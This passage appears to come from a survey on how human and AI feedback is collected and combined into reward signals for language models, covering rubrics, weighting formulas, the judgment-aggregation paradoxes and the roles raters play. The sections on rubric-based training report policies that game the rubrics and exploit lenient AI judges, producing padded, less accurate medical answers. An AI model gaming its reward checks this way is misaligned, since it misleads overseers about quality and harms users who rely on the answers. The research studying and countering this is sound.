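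The models also had different starting points. The researchers trained the model for ordinary comparisons directly from the original model. They first trained the models for edits and rewrites to imitate the finished rewrites. That step alone did not raise the rating (second row of the table), but it could have made the later training more effective. The best-performing training formula also differed between the two groups.

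A fairer test would give every model the same starting point and training formula, and have the AI rewrite some responses using people's marks and others using its own marks. It would also need larger models. The experiment used one with eight billion parameters, and a much stronger model might produce fewer of these faults or find them more easily without help.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) studied reward models for AI-generated images and found that, with a fixed budget, detailed feedback led to worse models than simple ratings in some settings. Detailed feedback helped more in controlled settings where the researchers knew which attributes mattered. In most real tasks, somebody has to work out which attributes to ask about, and may choose badly.

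### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

Raters can avoid a fixed list of attributes by writing about whatever they notice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, turned such comments into item-level labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They started with an existing dataset in which up to three people had each written a paragraph about a response, and processed it as follows:

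1. An AI model, DeepSeek V3, lists the principles that a paragraph mentions, such as "clarity". For each, it quotes a supporting passage and says whether the response satisfies the principle: yes, no or partially.
2. A program removes principles if the quotation does not closely match the rater's text.
3. The researchers remove the "partially" answers, because people mean different things by them, and any principle that amounts to overall helpfulness.
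4. They keep a principle only if all the other raters of that response mentioned something similar.

The last step is by far the strictest. Only about 100,000 of about 1.2 million principles remained, or 33,000 after combining those with the same meaning. Three volunteers each checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the AI model's work in 88.9% of cases.

The researchers then trained a reward model to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". A 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2, and a 50% chance gives zero.

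They compared this with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for the same prompts and responses. The tests measure how often each model identifies the better response.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | Yes-or-no principles |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| RM-Bench, smaller models | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| JudgeBench, smaller models | 62.9% | 64.0% |

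The larger models had 70 billion parameters and the smaller ones 8 billion, so the method's advantage may depend on a capable starting model. The advantage also depends on the principle people supply during the test. Wang and colleagues chose different principles for different types of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 2.0.

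The principle chosen for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from finding wording that happens to work well on a particular test. The 2.0-point lead is a more cautious estimate of the gain for a user who couldn't search for such wording.

The method also improved a policy. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 44.0% on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult questions from users. It scored 55.6% after training with the principles and 47.5% after training with the Bradley–Terry model. Some of the difference may come from reasoning, because this test used a second version of the principle-based reward model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Bradley–Terry model gives a score immediately.

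The reasoning version was worse at judging some of the qualities that separate labels should help with. It scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, which covers clarity and repetition as well as accuracy, and this was below the Bradley–Terry model's score. Wang and colleagues suspect that it gives too much weight to correctness, because developers usually train reasoning models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The labelling effort also differed, since writing a paragraph about a response takes much longer than choosing between two.

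### Rubrics written and applied by AI

In much of the rubric-based training of 2025 and 2026, an AI model rather than a person writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight, and an AI judge applies them. The criteria might include "recommends the right drug", "gives the correct dose" and "explains when to seek urgent care".

Experts sometimes write the lists of criteria, as doctors did for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. But training needs far more prompts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used more than 32,000 medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from an automated collection. In a sample of 500 prompts, the rubrics had about 26 criteria each, so writing them all by hand would be a huge task.

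A list of criteria written in advance may also miss the differences that matter between two particular responses. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge first identifies those differences and then writes criteria for that pair. The judge follows a general guideline on what to prioritise and which faults are unacceptable. It compares the responses on each criterion using a scale from −2 to 2.

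People influence this system by shaping the guideline. The researchers improved the general version automatically, by testing which changes made the judge agree more often with about 2,000 human preferences. The system still depends on those verdicts about whole responses, even though its reward comes from separate criteria. Experts can examine mistakes in their field and edit the guideline without retraining the judge. The system did better than conventional reward models on four benchmarks and also improved policies during training.

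Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested rubrics for questions about images. Several AI models drafted a checklist for each question, using human answers where those were reliable. A judge scored each response three times, giving full, partial or no credit on every criterion, and the researchers used the middle score. They trained on pairs in which one response met nearly all the essential criteria and the other clearly failed at least some.

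Choosing pairs by ratings of the parts raised the policy's average score on three tests from 81.1 to 82.7. When the researchers chose pairs by outcome instead and kept everything else the same, the score fell to 75.8. The experiment supports more detailed feedback, although AI models supplied the judgments in both cases.

Rubrics don't always help the judge, however. They raised one judge's average accuracy across five tests from 71.7% to 74.8%, but lowered its accuracy on one of those tests from 70.7% to 69.1%. On the same test, they lowered a larger judge's accuracy by more than three points.

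### Cost and agreement

The extra time that item-level rating takes depends on the task. The 9% figure from CH-Wang and colleagues is for highlighting and excludes unusually long sessions, to reduce the influence of breaks. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers took more than twice as long with detailed rubrics as with comparisons.

Long lists of small judgments can also be tedious, although evidence about fatigue is mostly indirect. Lightman and colleagues first asked people to label several alternatives for each step of a solution, but found this cumbersome because the alternatives were often repetitive and people spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. They switched to complete solutions and ended each task at the first error. They also mixed in questions with known answers and removed labellers whose accuracy fell too far. These problems could reflect boredom or confusion as well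 as fatigue.

Agreement depends heavily on what raters are judging. Researchers often measure it with κ (kappa), which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. CH-Wang and colleagues found a κ of 0.47 when raters judged which response was better. If chance would produce 50% agreement, this κ corresponds to about 74% agreement.

Their raters agreed far less on which passages to mark, but some of that disagreement may be only about boundaries. One rater might highlight "within 30 days", while another highlights the whole sentence about the deadline. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so they trained their reward model to judge whole sentences. This keeps most of the useful information about location without treating a difference of a few words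 as a conflict.

*RLBFF* deals with disagreement by filtering most of it out, which removed more than 90% of the principles. Keeping more or fewer of them gave worse results, so the filter seems well balanced for the paper's tests. Requiring consensus makes the labels cleaner, but it loses some expert knowledge because it also discards serious faults that only one person noticed, such as a misstated clause on page 31 of a contract.

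### When the list leaves something out

Separate ratings can train a worse model if they leave out an important quality, even when raters agree perfectly on every item. Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance and kept those for facts and completeness. With no penalty for irrelevant material, the easiest way to give a complete answer was to copy large amounts of text from the passages. The policy did this, and its answers became 76% longer.

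Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in rubrics with many more criteria. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on medical questions, using an AI judge that was good at applying the rubrics. Three stronger AI models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

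On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics are a plausible explanation, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than to list every way it could mislead someone.

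The researchers inferred this explanation from patterns in the results and have not yet tested it by changing the rubrics. All the evaluators were AI models, so doctors might judge the answers differently. But overall quality also declined in the three other training runs, on scientific questions as well as medical ones.

Developers can revise the list as the policy changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's responses to adapt the rubrics during training, and gives credit for supporting points as well as for mentioning them. Developers can also keep asking for verdicts on whole responses as a check, because in the medical experiment the rubric scores alone would have shown only that the model was improving.

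## How should separate ratings be combined into one reward?

A developer who has separate ratings of the diagnosis, the dose and the tone still needs a formula to combine them into one reward, and different formulas can favour different responses.

### Four formulas

Suppose two answers to the person with the symptoms get these scores out of 10. Answer A is warmer, and answer B is more careful about the dose.

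| | Diagnosis | Dose | Tone | Average | Lowest score | All at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 4 | No |
| Answer B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 | Yes |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, A wins because its higher score for tone makes up for its lower score for the dose. If the dose counts twice as much as each of the other criteria, the answers tie, and if it counts for more, B wins.

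If the reward is the lowest of the three scores, B wins by 6 to 4. An *all-must-pass rule* gives a reward of 1 if every score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. B wins with a threshold of 5, but with a threshold of 7 both answers get 0.

*Strict priority* ranks responses by the most important criterion and uses the others only to break ties. If diagnosis comes first, A wins by 8 to 7, however bad its dose is. To express this as one number, a developer can choose weights large enough that lower criteria can never outweigh a higher one. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the formula 121 × diagnosis + 11 × dose + tone does this, giving A 1,021 points and B 919.

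The formulas also reward different improvements. Under an equally weighted sum, one more point for tone raises A's reward as much as one more point for the dose. Under the lowest-score rule, A's reward rises only if its dose score does.

Developers can mix these rules. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, uses a weighted sum of scores on several dimensions, but gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent violates any of that dimension's non-negotiable criteria.

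### When every part has to be right

A sum is a poor measure of a proof or a long calculation, where one mistake can ruin the result. Emadi gives the example of a solution with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. On average 99 steps are right, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A sum can therefore favour the wrong policy. Another policy might write a perfect solution half the time and make ten mistakes the other half. It would average only 95 correct steps, but 50% of its solutions would be valid.

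Rewarding only fully correct solutions would fix this, but a weak policy would struggle to learn from such a reward. If each step is right with probability *p*, the expected number of correct steps is 100*p* and the chance of a perfect solution is *p*¹⁰⁰. A small improvement in *p* raises the second quantity by only *p*⁹⁹ times as much as the first. At *p* = 0.95 this factor is about 0.006, so the policy gets almost no encouragement to improve. Emadi proposes a mixture:

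(1 − λ) × expected number of correct steps + λ × chance that all steps are correct

Training starts with λ near 0 and raises it towards 1 as the policy gets better.

Adding the ratings is reasonable for a list of packing tips, since nine good tips are still useful alongside a bad one. In medical advice, good parts can make up for a minor flaw, such as a missing reminder to rest, but no number of them makes up for a dangerous dose.

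### How much do the weights matter?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining AI-written criteria for medical and scientific questions. In *explicit aggregation*, an AI judge checks each criterion and a program calculates a weighted sum. The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common pitfalls. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response one score from 1 to 10. The implicit method did better overall but, like any single overall rating, it hides how the criteria were weighed against each other.

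The importance labels made little difference. A model trained without them scored 38.8% on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for a model trained with them. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so the less important criteria were still useful.

A criterion's official weight can also differ from its real influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures each criterion's *reward gain*, the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion and for those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose the gain is 20 points for "gives the deadline" but only 5 for "is persuasive", because the judge is less certain about persuasiveness. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the second.

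Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain would give all criteria equal influence, but it also magnifies the judge's random errors on criteria with small gains. When Fan and colleagues tried this with a small judge, the share of groups whose responses were ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Capping extreme scores worked better. A model trained on the capped scores scored 52.2 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 when trained on the raw scores and 43.3 before training.

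Fan and colleagues also tried the importance weights that came with one of their datasets. These produced fewer perfectly ordered groups than equal weights in four of ten settings, more in four and the same number in two. Weights that a small network had learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine settings. However, the test treats the response that meets more criteria as the better one, and counts each criterion once. So it can show whether weights correct for a judge's uneven scoring, but not whether a correct dose should count for more than a kind tone.

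Some methods change the weights during training. *MetaRubric* adjusts the weights of groups of criteria in response to the policy's errors. *Focal Reward* (2026) points out that most such methods adjust the weights of broad objectives, and researchers have paid less attention to individual criteria.

### Meeting the criteria without improving

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents direct evidence that the formula matters. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions using the usual weighted sum, then scored it on HealthBench's detailed criteria and on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

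The researchers repeated the training with identically worded criteria and changed only how they combined them. An AI judge did all the scoring.

| Training reward | Detailed criteria | Doctors' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
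| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights made almost no difference, while grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. A sum can reward meeting an easy criterion as much as meeting a hard one. Suppose a policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently of each other. With equal weights, a ten-point improvement on any of the three raises the sum by the same amount. If success requires meeting all three, a ten-point improvement on the hard criterion raises the chance of success by 8.1 percentage points (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), while the same improvement on an easy one raises it by only 1.8 (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1).

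The problem was visible before any training. Editing the original model's answers to name a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The formula is probably not the only cause, because all the trained models in the table scored well below the original on the doctors' criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar decline on rubrics that seldom penalise faults, and both explanations could be right. The damage also depends on the subject. For writing, training with a weighted sum improved the corresponding score by 16 points.

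A stricter rule doesn't always help either. Giving partial credit for each group of criteria worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. When every criterion was put into a single group, all the responses within about two-thirds of the sampled sets got the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

A policy can also exploit a judge that applies good criteria badly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all errors, the judge had accepted a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Splitting such criteria might help, but it would also let the policy collect points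 for the easy part.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming in a similar way, by counting the criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. To reduce gaming, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy trains on a changing list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the criteria before training. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) changes the formula by recording which criteria depend on others. A response could then lose credit for explaining a dose if the dose was wrong.

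### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

In Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System, a judge compares two responses on each criterion instead of scoring each response separately, and a program takes a weighted average of the comparisons. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the first response scores +1, −2 and +2 against the second. The weighted average is (3 − 4 + 2) / 6 ≈ 0.17, so the first response wins narrowly. Requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, can add or subtract points or rule a response out.

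Comparing every pair among eight responses would take 28 comparisons. The system instead picks one response at random as a reference and compares the other seven with it.

Across four tests of choosing the better response, the comparisons were right 89.4% of the time on average, and separate scores based on the same principles 86.1%. Jia and colleagues then trained a policy with each method. The average result on five other tests was 71.3 with comparisons, 69.4 with separate scores and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. The evidence for better training is weaker than these averages suggest, because one test accounts for over 70% of the gain over the conventional reward model.

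Comparisons also bring back a voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose three equally important criteria rank responses X, Y and Z as follows:

- Accuracy: X, Y, Z
- Completeness: Y, Z, X
- Clarity: Z, X, Y

If every win counts the same, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two criteria to one. Comparing the responses against X gives the final order Z, X, Y, but comparing them against Y gives X, Y, Z. The random choice of reference therefore affects which response gets the highest reward. Separate scores avoid this problem because each response has a fixed total.

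### When raters disagree about the criteria

With several raters, the developer also has to combine their opinions. Suppose three raters judge whether an answer is accurate and whether it is relevant, and agree that a good answer must be both.

| | Accurate? | Relevant? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

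In the discursive dilemma, every rater is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. Grandi illustrates this with three judges in a contract case. Unlike Anscombe's paradox, it arises even though everyone uses the same explicit rule to reach a verdict.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two ways to resolve this conflict. The *premise-based procedure* takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, so the answer counts as good. The *conclusion-based procedure* takes a majority vote only on the verdict, so the answer does not count as good. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the conclusion-based procedure never produces a complete set of group opinions. A developer who used it would know that the answer had failed, but not whether the group thought it was inaccurate or irrelevant.

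When a verdict requires every criterion, the premise-based procedure is more lenient than the conclusion-based one. If a majority calls an answer good, the same people must think it accurate and relevant. Any answer that passes under the conclusion-based procedure therefore also passes under the premise-based one, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out. The gap can grow quickly as a rubric gets longer. Suppose there are many raters and ten criteria, and each rater independently has a 90% chance of accepting each criterion. Every criterion will almost certainly win a majority, but only about 35% of the raters will accept all ten.

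Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose three raters each judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If an answer is both accurate and relevant, the premise-based procedure approves it 61% of the time and the conclusion-based one 49%. If the answer is accurate but irrelevant, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves it 17% of the time and the conclusion-based one 11%. A developer who worries most about approving bad answers might therefore choose the conclusion-based procedure.

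### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the dilemma is part of a general problem. They consider groups that judge at least two basic propositions, such as "accurate" and "relevant", as well as their combination and the opposite of each statement. They ask for a procedure that meets four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** It works for any combination of opinions, provided that each person's own opinions are complete and consistent.
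- **Anonymity:** It doesn't matter who holds which opinions.
- **Systematicity:** The group's judgment of a proposition depends only on people's judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows logically from them.

No procedure meets all four conditions, as the example of the three raters shows. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many raters support it, and that the same rule applies to every statement. If two supporters out of three are enough, the group accepts "accurate", "relevant" and "not good", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group rejects "accurate" and must accept "not accurate", which has only one supporter. One supporter must then be enough for any statement, so the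 group also accepts "good", which contradicts "not accurate".

Any workable procedure must give up at least one desirable property. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it ignores the raters' verdicts on whether the answer is good. The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness, and letting one expert decide gives up anonymity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* discusses distance-based procedures, which can choose the consistent set of judgments closest to those of the group's members. Here three sets tie for closest, so the group would still need a tie-breaking rule.

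Universal domain may be the easiest condition to relax, since real opinions often follow a pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the problem disappears if people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority opinions are consistent. The three raters can't be lined up this way. Rater 1 would have to stand at one end, because only rater 1 calls the answer good. Raters 2 and 3 would then both have to stand next to rater 1, but only one of them can.

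### Which step should come first?

A developer with item-level ratings from several people can first combine the criteria within each rater, as the conclusion-based procedure does, or first combine the raters within each criterion, as the premise-based one does. The order makes no difference if both steps are averages, every rater has scored every criterion and the same weights apply to everyone:

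average of (w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × relevance) = w₁ × average accuracy + w₂ × average relevance

It also makes no difference if both steps take the lowest score, because the result is the lowest number in the whole grid either way.

When a reward combines averaging across raters with taking the lowest score across criteria, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose one rater gives an answer 9 for accuracy and 3 for relevance, and another gives it 3 and 9. Taking each rater's lowest score first gives 3 and 3, which average to 3. Averaging each criterion first gives 6 and 6, so the lowest is 6. The score of 3 is the better summary if each rater found a real fault that the other missed, but if both low scores are mistakes, averaging first removes some of the error.

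Medians can cause the same problem. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the three raters' totals for accuracy and relevance are 2, 1 and 1, so the median total is 1. But the median for each criterion is also 1, and those medians add up to 2. Yu and colleagues take the median for each criterion first, then add the medians using weights from 1 to 3. This seems sensible in their case, because the three scores come from repeated runs of one AI judge and differ mainly through random error.

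Raters may also weight the criteria differently. Suppose one rater gives accuracy 90% of the weight and relevance 10%, and scores an answer 10 for accuracy and 0 for relevance, for a total of 9. Another rater reverses both the weights and the scores and also reaches 9, so the average of their totals is 9. If the developer averages each criterion across raters first, both averages are 5, and the reward is 5 under any shared weights that add up to 1. This method loses the information that each rater likes the answer for the quality they care about most.

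## How do raters differ from voters?

Voters have a right to take part in a decision, and they keep that right however they vote. Raters take part only if a company chooses them, and the company tells them what to look for and can stop hiring them if it dislikes their judgments.

Raters can be screened for agreement with the people who hire them, whereas voters in a democracy don't lose their vote for disagreeing with the government. OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented example of such screening. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments, though they treated this as a soft limit. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes two standard checks of this kind: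 agreement among raters and agreement with experts.

A company that screens raters on their verdicts about whole responses also selects them for how they weigh qualities such as accuracy and warmth. Suppose the company's researchers care more about accuracy than warmth, and an applicant has the opposite priorities. The applicant and the researchers agree about which answer is more accurate and which is warmer, but they pick different winners whenever the warmer answer is less accurate, so the applicant may fail the test. Once such applicants are screened out, agreement among the remaining raters is poor evidence of how the public would make the trade-off.

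Raters also apply a standard set by someone else. A voter can reject a bill for any reason, but InstructGPT's raters had to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore choose a helpful but risky answer during training and reject it in the evaluation without changing their mind about any part of it. Values inferred from these choices would partly reflect OpenAI's instructions.

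Voters usually have to live with the result of a vote, while raters seldom act on the answers they judge. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what each customer wanted. Someone about to take a medicine has a much stronger reason to check the dose than a paid rater working through a batch of answers. Anthropic's researchers didn't expect their early crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although they could have checked the links with one click. A rater's verdict on a bundle may therefore not reflect the items that matter most to the user.

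### An unlimited set of options

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings more formally. Social choice theory usually assumes a fixed list of options that every voter can rank in full. Each rater judges only a few samples from an infinite set of possible prompts and responses, with no guarantee about who judges which. If one rater approves of a blunt answer about a headache and another rejects a blunt answer about a divorce, they may disagree about bluntness, or they may both think it suits the first subject but not the second.

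Raters also have little control over what goes into a bundle. Legislators can amend a bill before they vote on it, but a rater who wants the accurate dose from one answer and the kind tone from another normally has to choose one answer. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers could instead let raters supply the response they would have preferred. Raters could then combine the qualities they want, but each prompt would take much more work.

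An election picks a winner from a list of candidates, but RLHF has to produce a reward model that can score responses nobody has rated. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that also assigns a score to every possible future candidate. A vote for a bill with one bad clause helps pass only that bill, while a thumbs-up for an answer with the wrong drug dose can raise the scores of many other answers.

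Dai and Fleisig therefore adapt some traditional requirements for voting rules. They describe each prompt and response together as a list of numerical features, and each person's opinion of it as a weighted sum of those features. Under their version of *unanimity*, if everyone in the population values one response more highly than another by some margin, the reward model should score it higher by at least that margin. This is demanding because the population includes people who gave no ratings, and the responses may be ones no rater saw. Other requirements, such as a ban on ties, matter much less when nobody has to pick a single winner.

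Their version of the Condorcet requirement, which they describe as capturing majority preference, is less faithful to the original. It requires the reward model to favour a response if people value it more highly on average. But if two people prefer a response by 1 point each and a third prefers the alternative by 5, the average favours the alternative by 1 point even though most people prefer the response. The weighted sum also assumes separable preferences, unless the list of features includes interactions between items.

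### Three roles for a rater

Suppose a rater marks an answer as harmful and the developers think it is harmless. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that how the developers should respond depends on the rater's role, which developers seldom make explicit.

Under the *extension* model, raters answer as the developers would in cases that the developers have no time to consider, so the developers can overrule any verdict they disagree with. Under the *evidence* model, raters know something that the developers don't, either about the facts or about what a community believes, which gives the developers a reason to reconsider their own opinion. Under the *authority* model, raters represent the wider population and have some right to decide. The developers should follow the raters' decision even if they remain convinced that it is wrong, as a government follows the result of a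 binding referendum.

Each role calls for different choices at every stage:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the developers' answers or with other raters | One yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare with other raters | One yes or no is usually enough |
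| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to say this?" | Neither comparison is suitable | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

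The raters' role also affects how serious it is when their verdicts on bundles conflict with their opinions on items. In the five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox, each item had majority support but the package lost. If raters only extend the developers' judgment, such a conflict is an error, and the developers can settle it by consulting their own opinion of each item. If raters have authority, there is reason to respect both the majority's verdict on the package and its opinions on the items, and developers who pick whichever they prefer take the decision back from the raters.

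Coyne thinks some combinations of roles are incoherent. Authority and extension are incompatible because raters can't represent the public independently if the company selects them for agreeing with its staff. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because a rater can't follow both the company's idea of harm and an independent one when the two differ. The exception is a company that itself aims to track the facts or the community's standards, which should choose raters who are good at doing so rather than raters who resemble its staff.

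Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne gives the example of juries, which he takes from the philosopher David Estlund. People may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random.

Screening raters for agreement with a company's staff can bias a sample recruited to represent the public. Suppose 40% of the public finds a certain kind of joke offensive, and a company recruits a representative sample to measure this. The company also removes people who often disagree with its staff, who like such jokes. If this removes half of the people who object to the jokes and no one else, the remaining objectors make up 20% of the original sample and the others 60%. The company would then estimate that 25% of the public objects, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

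Vague instructions can cause a similar problem, which Coyne calls *fragmentation*. InstructGPT's guidance asked raters, in part, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might judge "harmless" by OpenAI's standards, another by the public's, and a third by their own. The developers would then get answers to three different questions under one label. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often disagree, though he has no experiment to show how much.

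### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early crowdworkers

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension because its researchers said they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and selected raters partly for agreement with themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting preferences might not match those of any broader group. The selection process mostly fits extension, but the researchers also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which seems to treat the raters as a source of evidence.

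Screening did not make InstructGPT's raters unusually consistent with each other. They agreed 73% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures are a reason not to assume that people who agree with the researchers will agree with one another on whole responses.

In Anthropic's early project, crowdworkers chatted with an AI model, wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They selected workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, rather than filtering them by agreement, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies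 this approach as the evidence model.

However, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection. Training on each comparison also gives more influence to people who work faster. A rater who makes 1,000 comparisons has ten times as much weight as one who makes 100, whereas an ordinary election would give them equal weight.

The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which gives a κ of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. This would be alarming under the extension model, but it is harder to interpret under the evidence model because the crowdworkers may have noticed things the researchers missed, or may have judged carelessly.

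Coyne also criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which would dilute their independent judgment. This criticism may be mistaken, because the researchers described the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

### Giving the public a say

Two later projects asked members of the public how AI should behave. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never come across generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

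Participants voted on short statements about what an AI should do, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained. This process avoids bundled verdicts from the start, because each person votes on one idea at a time and can propose new ones.

To choose the winning statements, the researchers grouped participants who voted similarly, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement backed by 95% of one group and 30% of the other would score only 0.285, although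 it would win an ordinary majority vote with 62.5% if the groups were the same size.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That is only partly fair, because the formula protects the smaller of the two opinion groups from the larger, though it doesn't protect someone whose views are unusual in both groups.

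Huang and colleagues split the most popular statements into 95 ideas, merged those that overlapped and turned them into principles for an AI judge to follow. They then trained one model with these principles and another with Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half of their concepts, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

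The researchers also left the model to decide how to weigh one principle against another. The public's list includes principles favoring concise answers and balanced answers, but covering both sides fully usually makes an answer longer. Participants had voted on each principle separately, so their votes did not establish which should take priority when two conflicted.

OpenAI instead started with whole responses. After pilot studies of similar size, it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to sensitive questions (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

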